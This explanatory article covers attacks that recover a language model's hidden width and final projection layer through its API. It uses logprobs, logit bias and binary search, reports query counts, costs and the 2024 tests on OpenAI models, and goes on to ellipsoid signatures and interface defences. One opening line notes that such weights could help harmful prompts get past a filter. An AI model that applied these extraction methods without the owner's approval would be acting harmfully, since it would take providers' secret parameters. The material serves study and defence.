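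They suggest that this could help harmful requests get past a prompt filter. But they found the weights by querying the model on the real prompt, which the filter could block. They expect that another model could supply the weights, but left that for future work.

The approximation improves only slowly as the rank increases. In a follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) measured the average error per logit for OLMo2-1B at ranks from 5 to 500. The error fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1, so halving it would take about 1,000 times the rank. They also proved that an algorithm can efficiently learn an approximate copy of a model by querying its logits, but the proof assumes that the error falls much faster than this, so it doesn't yet cover OLMo2-1B.

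## Recovering a language model's final projection from its outputs

The singular values of a model's outputs give its hidden width, h, and the matching singular vectors give its final projection up to an unknown h-by-h matrix. Normalization narrows this ambiguity to a rotation, but queries can't remove it completely. In 2024, researchers used the method on two of OpenAI's commercial models for less than $20.

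### The projection times an unknown matrix

As before, Q = WH, where the columns of Q are the logit vectors for n prompts and the columns of H are the unseen hidden vectors. The singular value decomposition factors Q as UΣVᵀ, where Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values and the columns of U and V are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The observer keeps only the h singular values above rounding error, so Σ is h-by-h.

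Because VᵀV is the identity matrix, multiplying Q by V gives

UΣ = QV = WHV = WG

where G = HV is an h-by-h matrix. The observer can calculate UΣ from the outputs alone. It has rank h, so G must be invertible.

For the four-token model in the previous section, the singular values were 9 and 3, and the decomposition gives the following.

| Token | True row of W | Recovered row of UΣ |
|---|---|---|
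| 1 | (1, 0) | (3.67, 1.22) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (3.67, −1.22) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (7.35, 0) |
| 4 | (1, −1) | (0, 2.45) |

G preserves linear relations between tokens but can change the angles between them. In both columns, the third row is the sum of the first two and the fourth is their difference. The first two rows of W are perpendicular, but the corresponding recovered rows are about 37 degrees apart.

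The observer can also convert any new output into a hidden vector, but the result is G⁻¹ times the true vector. In LLaMA 7B, G has about 17 million entries and the projection has 131 million.

### Why outputs cannot determine G

Two models can give identical outputs for every prompt but have different final projections. A transformer without normalization illustrates why. Its residual stream x is the sum of the token's embedding and the contributions of all the attention and feed-forward blocks. Each block multiplies the stream by input weights M, applies its nonlinear steps, and multiplies the result by output weights before adding it to the stream.

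Now choose any invertible h-by-h matrix S and build a second model:

1. Multiply the embeddings and every block's output weights and biases by S.
2. Replace each block's input weights M with MS⁻¹.
3. Replace the final projection W with WS⁻¹.

The stream is x in the first model and Sx in the second. Each block in the second model computes MS⁻¹ · Sx = Mx, so its nonlinear steps receive the same inputs as in the first. The final projection gives WS⁻¹ · Sx = Wx, so the logits match for every prompt. Whether the projection is W or WS⁻¹ therefore cannot be determined from any set of queries.

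Normalization restricts S. If S doubles every entry, normalization cancels the doubling because it divides each vector by its size, but WS⁻¹ is still half of W, so the logits are halved. The argument still works if S is orthogonal, so that it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Normalizing Sx then gives S times the normalized x, and the same three replacements leave the outputs unchanged once each learned scale is merged into the weights after it. LayerNorm also subtracts the average, so S must map the all-ones vector to itself or its negative. Carlini and colleagues prove these cases and allow for the small constant ε that real networks add to avoid dividing by zero.

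### Information that would fix G

An observer who knew some of the hidden vectors could solve for G. Each known vector gives h equations for the h² entries of G, so h linearly independent vectors are enough. This is why Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, who could compute the hidden vectors with a public encoder, did not face this ambiguity. A service that keeps the whole model secret doesn't reveal any hidden vectors.

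Quantization might also help, because if the true weights lie on a known grid, very few of the infinitely many matrices UΣG⁻¹ will have all their entries on it. If the inputs were known, the observer could estimate each weight and round it separately, but because G is unknown, the observer has to find a single G that puts every weight on the grid at once. Carlini and colleagues point out that this problem is NP-hard in general (no known efficient method solves every case) and that some public-key encryption is based on similar problems. Particular cases may still be easy.

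If all the entries in a row share one grid, even a solution would not determine the order or signs of W's columns, because changing either keeps the weights on the grid. The approach may also have few targets. Finlayson and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that the final projection is usually left unquantized, although Carlini and colleagues describe large production models as typically stored in 4 or 8 bits.

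### Measuring the error after alignment

The recovered matrix is in unknown coordinates, so its entries can't be compared directly with those of W. Carlini and colleagues first find the h-by-h matrix that brings the two as close together as possible, by solving h separate least-squares problems, each with one equation per token and h unknowns. They then report the remaining root-mean-square (RMS) difference. The test requires the true W, so it works only on open models or with the owner's help.

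On the six open models from the width tests, the error was 0.0004 and 0.0006 for the two GPT-2 models, and between 0.00003 and 0.00008 for the Pythia and LLaMA models. The error for a randomly initialized model is about 0.02, so the recovered matrices were roughly 30 to 700 times closer to the real weights.

The alignment can't explain much of this agreement. For LLaMA 7B, fitting each 32,000-entry column with the 4,096 columns of an unrelated random matrix would typically account for about 13% of the sum of squares, which would reduce the RMS error by only 7%.

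### Rebuilding the logits from a few logprobs

No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned a full logit vector. OpenAI's interface returned the five highest logprobs and let customers add a bias between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Developers use this bias to encourage or ban certain words, but an observer can also use it to bring any token into the top five.

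Adding a bias to one token changes the constant that separates logprobs from logits. The observer avoids this problem by comparing two tokens in the same answer. Let R be the most likely token for a prompt, with logit z_R, and let token i have logit zᵢ. The observer adds a bias B to token i and receives the logprobs y_R and yᵢ. The constant cancels, leaving

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Suppose the logits are 10 for R and 2 for token i. Adding a bias of 10 to token i raises its logit to 12, so its logprob is 2 higher than R's. Subtracting the bias from this difference gives −8, the original logit difference. R's logit remains unknown, so the observer sets it to zero.

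Each answer has room for R and four other tokens, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 queries per prompt. Measuring the width takes far fewer queries, because slightly more than h tokens are enough.

The observer can get logits for several prompts from one query by making the model repeat a token. A large bias on that token forces the model to keep outputting it, while a smaller bias on four other tokens keeps them in the top five. Each repetition makes the prompt one token longer and so produces a new hidden vector. Repeating the token m times reduces the number of queries by a factor of m.

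Carlini and colleagues also worked out methods for more restrictive interfaces. If the interface returns only the top logprob and allows only a bias of 0 or −1, the observer can lower one token's logit by 1 and measure how much the top logprob rises. Lowering the logit of a token with a probability of 10% raises the top logprob by about 0.065. If the interface returns no logprobs, the observer can use a binary search to find the smallest bias that makes the model choose a given token. That bias equals the gap between the token's logit and the top token's logit.

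| What the interface returns | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | Compare with a reference token | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top five logprobs | Use all five places, without a reference | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Top logprob only | Lower one token by 1 | 6.1 | 1 |
| Text only | Binary search, one token at a time | 7.2 | 10 |
| Text only | Search with biases on many tokens at once | 18.0 | 3.7 |

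In theory, the second method needs only 0.2 queries per logit. But with a large bias, the five chosen tokens take nearly all the probability, and the calculation depends on the tiny remainder, so rounding errors force extra queries. Under simplifying assumptions about how the logits vary, the last method needs at most about twice the minimum number of queries possible for any text-only attack.

### The 2024 attacks on OpenAI's models

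Carlini and colleagues applied the first method to five OpenAI models. OpenAI approved the tests in advance and confirmed all five widths.

| Model | Width | Cost of the width | Cost of the projection | RMS error after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | Not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | Not attempted |
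| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | Not attempted |

They recovered the full projection only for ada and babbage, and recovered only the width for the other three to keep the weights secret. The evidence for the full attack on a commercial model comes from these two small, old models, which OpenAI had announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* would be unavailable from January 4, 2024. The estimates for the larger models are still credible because the method is the same and the width measurement, which uses the same queries on fewer tokens, was correct.

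The projection is a small part of a model, about 2% of the parameters in LLaMA 7B. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of learning it and no obvious way to recover the layer below. But they suggested that knowing the projection could help with other attacks, or reveal whether a provider's fine-tuning service changes the last layer.

### From a sphere to an ellipsoid

Before the learned scale and shift, RMSNorm gives all hidden vectors the same length, which puts them on a sphere. A linear layer stretches and rotates that sphere into an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an ellipse, and the shift moves the ellipsoid's centre. The model's logits lie on this ellipsoid.

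The observer can find the ellipsoid by fitting it to the outputs. In any set of h coordinates for the output space, its points p satisfy

(p − c)ᵀA(p − c) = 1

where c is the centre and A is a symmetric matrix. After expanding the product and rescaling, the equation is linear in h(h + 3)/2 unknown coefficients, so about h²/2 outputs determine them. The observer then factorizes A as MᵀM. The matrix M turns the ellipsoid back into a sphere, and M⁻¹ turns the sphere into the ellipsoid, as the model's final layer does.

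For example, the ellipse p₁²/4 + p₂² = 1 is twice as long as it is wide. Here A has 1/4 and 1 on its diagonal, and M⁻¹ has 2 and 1. The layer produces the same ellipse whether it only stretches a circle to twice its width or turns the circle by 30 degrees before stretching it.

The ambiguity is now a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, instead of an arbitrary invertible matrix. This roughly halves the number of unknowns, from h² to h(h − 1)/2. The observer also learns the true lengths of the token vectors (the rows of W with the normalization's learned scale merged in) and the angles between them, because rotations and reflections preserve both. For models with RMSNorm, the residual-network argument shows that an observer can't learn anything more about W from outputs alone.

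With LayerNorm, the sphere has one fewer dimension. Finlayson and colleagues therefore subtract one output from all the others before fitting, and recover the shift afterwards.

Carlini and colleagues tried the idea on Pythia-14M, a very small open model. Their method can fit any quadratic surface, and Finlayson and colleagues found that on small models it sometimes returned one that wasn't an ellipsoid. This happens because the ε in the normalization slightly shortens the hidden vectors, by varying amounts. Finlayson and colleagues switched to a method that can return only ellipsoids and tested it on a model with a million parameters and a width of 64. The recovered stretches, rotation and shift were close to the true ones, although the stretches were consistently a little too small. The effect of ε is weaker in larger models.

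### The cost of fitting the ellipsoid

For production models, the main obstacle is the number of outputs required, which is about 8.4 million for a model of width h = 4,096. Each output takes many queries because the interface returns only a few logprobs at a time. The observer can reduce the number of queries by collecting h complete outputs, then recording only the logprobs of the same h tokens for every later prompt and calculating the rest. Even so, the total number of queries grows slightly faster than h³.

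Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost at $1,056 for babbage-002 and $150,699 for gpt-3.5-turbo, using OpenAI's September 2025 prices. The cost would be over $16 million for a model as wide as Llama 3 70B at gpt-4-turbo's prices. The gpt-3.5-turbo figure assumes a width of 4,650, the upper limit from their earlier measurement. If the width is 4,096, the cost falls to around $103,000, which is many times the $2,000 to $8,000 that Carlini and colleagues estimated for recovering W up to G.

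Fitting the surface is also slow, because solving about h²/2 equations in as many unknowns takes time proportional to h⁶. Doubling the width makes the fit take 64 times as long. Finlayson and colleagues timed their program on 64 processor cores at widths from 8 to 256. Extrapolating from those times, they suggest that the fit would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model, though they warn against taking the number too literally.

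The warning is justified because the time depends heavily on the hardware. At a width of 4,096, solving the linear system by ordinary methods takes roughly 6 × 10²⁰ operations and about 560 terabytes of memory. One computer can't do that, but a supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second could finish in minutes if it kept all its processors busy. Finlayson and colleagues say the difficulty is only polynomial, far short of what cryptographers require, and they can't rule out a faster method. Rounding in the logprobs may be a bigger problem, since nobody has shown that the fit stays accurate at this scale.

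### Using the ellipsoid to verify outputs

Finlayson and colleagues propose using the ellipsoid as a signature. A provider would give its final-layer parameters to a trusted third party, such as a regulator's laboratory. To check whether a set of logprobs came from the model, the third party would map the logprobs back to the sphere's space and check whether the result has the right length. This requires neither the prompt nor the rest of the model. If a customer sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied producing it, the third party could determine whether the answer came from the provider's model.

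They tried the ellipsoid test on four open models: OLMo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss. Before each check, they moved the other models' outputs into the target model's output space, so that only the ellipsoid could be used to distinguish them. The target model's outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to its ellipsoid than any other model's were. The test even distinguished OLMo 2 from its second-to-last training checkpoint.

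The output space is a weaker signature than the ellipsoid, since anyone who has recovered UΣ can make up logprobs that lie in it. Making up a point on the ellipsoid seems to require fitting the ellipsoid first. However, someone could save genuine outputs and arrange them so that their most likely tokens spell out a text the model never wrote. Keeping a record of every output would expose this, but would take considerable resources. One could also use another model to try to reconstruct the prompt behind each output and check that the sequence makes sense.

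The proposal suits a provider that wants to be accountable, because a provider can remove the signature by altering the logprobs or not returning them.

### Noise and the layer below

Adding noise to the logits protects the projection better than it protects the width. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026), by an independent researcher, tested both on a toy model with 64 hidden dimensions and logits with a typical size of about 1, using noise with a standard deviation σ between 0.0001 and 1. The method found the right width at every noise level, although at σ = 1 the 64th singular value was only 2.6 times the 65th. The error in the recovered projection, after allowing for an unknown rotation, was about 0.03σ.

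Without noise, aligning the recovered matrix by a rotation worked as well as aligning it by an arbitrary matrix, down to rounding error. This agrees with the theory that only a rotation remains unknown.

Khilar then put a small feed-forward block below the final layer. The block's inputs varied in only 8 of the 64 dimensions, so its first weight matrix, with 32 rows and 64 columns, could change freely along the other 56. That left 1,792 of its 2,048 weights undetermined, however many outputs an observer collected. The outputs didn't determine the number of neurons either, because two extra neurons with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights cancel each other. A block with 34 neurons can therefore behave exactly like one with 32.

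Together, the block's outputs spanned 40 dimensions, but small neighbourhoods of them varied in only seven or eight. This gap shows that a nonlinear layer has bent a narrow activation into a wider space. The singular values alone would not show this.

Khilar concludes that the attack stops at one layer because the outputs lack the information, not because researchers lack the right method. The toy model doesn't establish this for real transformers. It leaves 87.5% of the weights undetermined because its inputs span only 8 of 64 dimensions, the same rank deficiency that affects an exposed layer. Wang and colleagues found that the residual stream in real language models has an effective rank of about 90% of its width, so rank deficiency would leave a much smaller share of the weights undetermined. An attacker would still have to recover a nonlinear block without seeing its inputs, and nobody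 has published a way to do that for a production model.

### Defences in the interface

The attack depends on seeing many logits for the same hidden vector, which the adjustable bias makes possible. If customers could learn only the 20 highest logprobs for each prompt, each new prompt would give 19 differences between logits but add a hidden vector with h unknown entries. For any realistic width, the unknowns would grow faster than the equations, so collecting more prompts would never determine the projection.

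Removing the logit bias is therefore the simplest defence, but developers use the bias to keep outputs in a fixed format and to steer a model without retraining it. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of banned tokens, which would preserve some of those uses.

A provider can also keep both features but stop the bias from affecting the top logprobs. OpenAI did this after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, and Google also changed its interface. This makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because the text-only search still works wherever the bias affects which token the model chooses. That search needs about 15 times as many queries per logit, which would raise the estimated cost for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct from $2,000 to roughly $30,000, enough to deter a curious student but still affordable for a competitor.

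Noise added to the logprobs has to be the same every time a customer repeats a prompt, or the observer can average it out. Even if it is the same, using more prompts should reduce its effect on the recovered projection. Noise also makes the logprobs less useful, and the observer could probably still find the width, as in Khilar's tests.

The limit on logits per prompt is also hard to set. To hide any width of h or more, a provider that shows five logprobs at a time could allow only h/5 biased queries per prompt. It would have to choose this limit independently of the model's real width, or the limit would reveal that width. Providers could instead look for suspicious patterns of queries, but attackers have often evaded such detectors in other settings.

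Of these defences, separating or removing the features is the most reliable, because it works even if the provider doesn't recognize the attacker. It doesn't protect projections that someone has already extracted, but those lose most of their value when the provider retires the model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for babbage-002 and the two gpt-3.5-turbo models from the 2024 tests.

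### What interfaces offer in late 2026

Logprobs have become harder to get from Google's newest models. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* shows developers how to request them, along with the top alternative tokens, on its Vertex AI cloud service. But in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported getting none from those two models, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, developers described requests that had worked until that day and then failed with an error saying the model didn't support logprobs. One developer lost access on Gemini 2.5 too. *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* reports that Google's newer interface has no setting for them. These threads are good evidence of what developers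 experienced, but they don't show whether Google meant the change to be permanent.

OpenAI's documentation is clearer about logprobs than about the token bias. Its *Create chat completion* page still lists a bias from −100 to 100 and up to 20 top logprobs, but warns that support varies by model. According to *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave out logprobs unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so those two return no logprobs. Two older families without built-in reasoning, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, remain available until January 14, 2027, according to OpenAI's retirement schedule.

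Neither document makes clear whether the GPT-6 models accept a token bias. In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that customers could still use workarounds with the bias to find the logprob of any token on a handful of OpenAI's models. If GPT-6 Luna accepts the bias in the same way, an observer could still measure its width and recover its projection up to G. If it returns only the top 20 logprobs for each prompt, the observer would have too few equations to do either.
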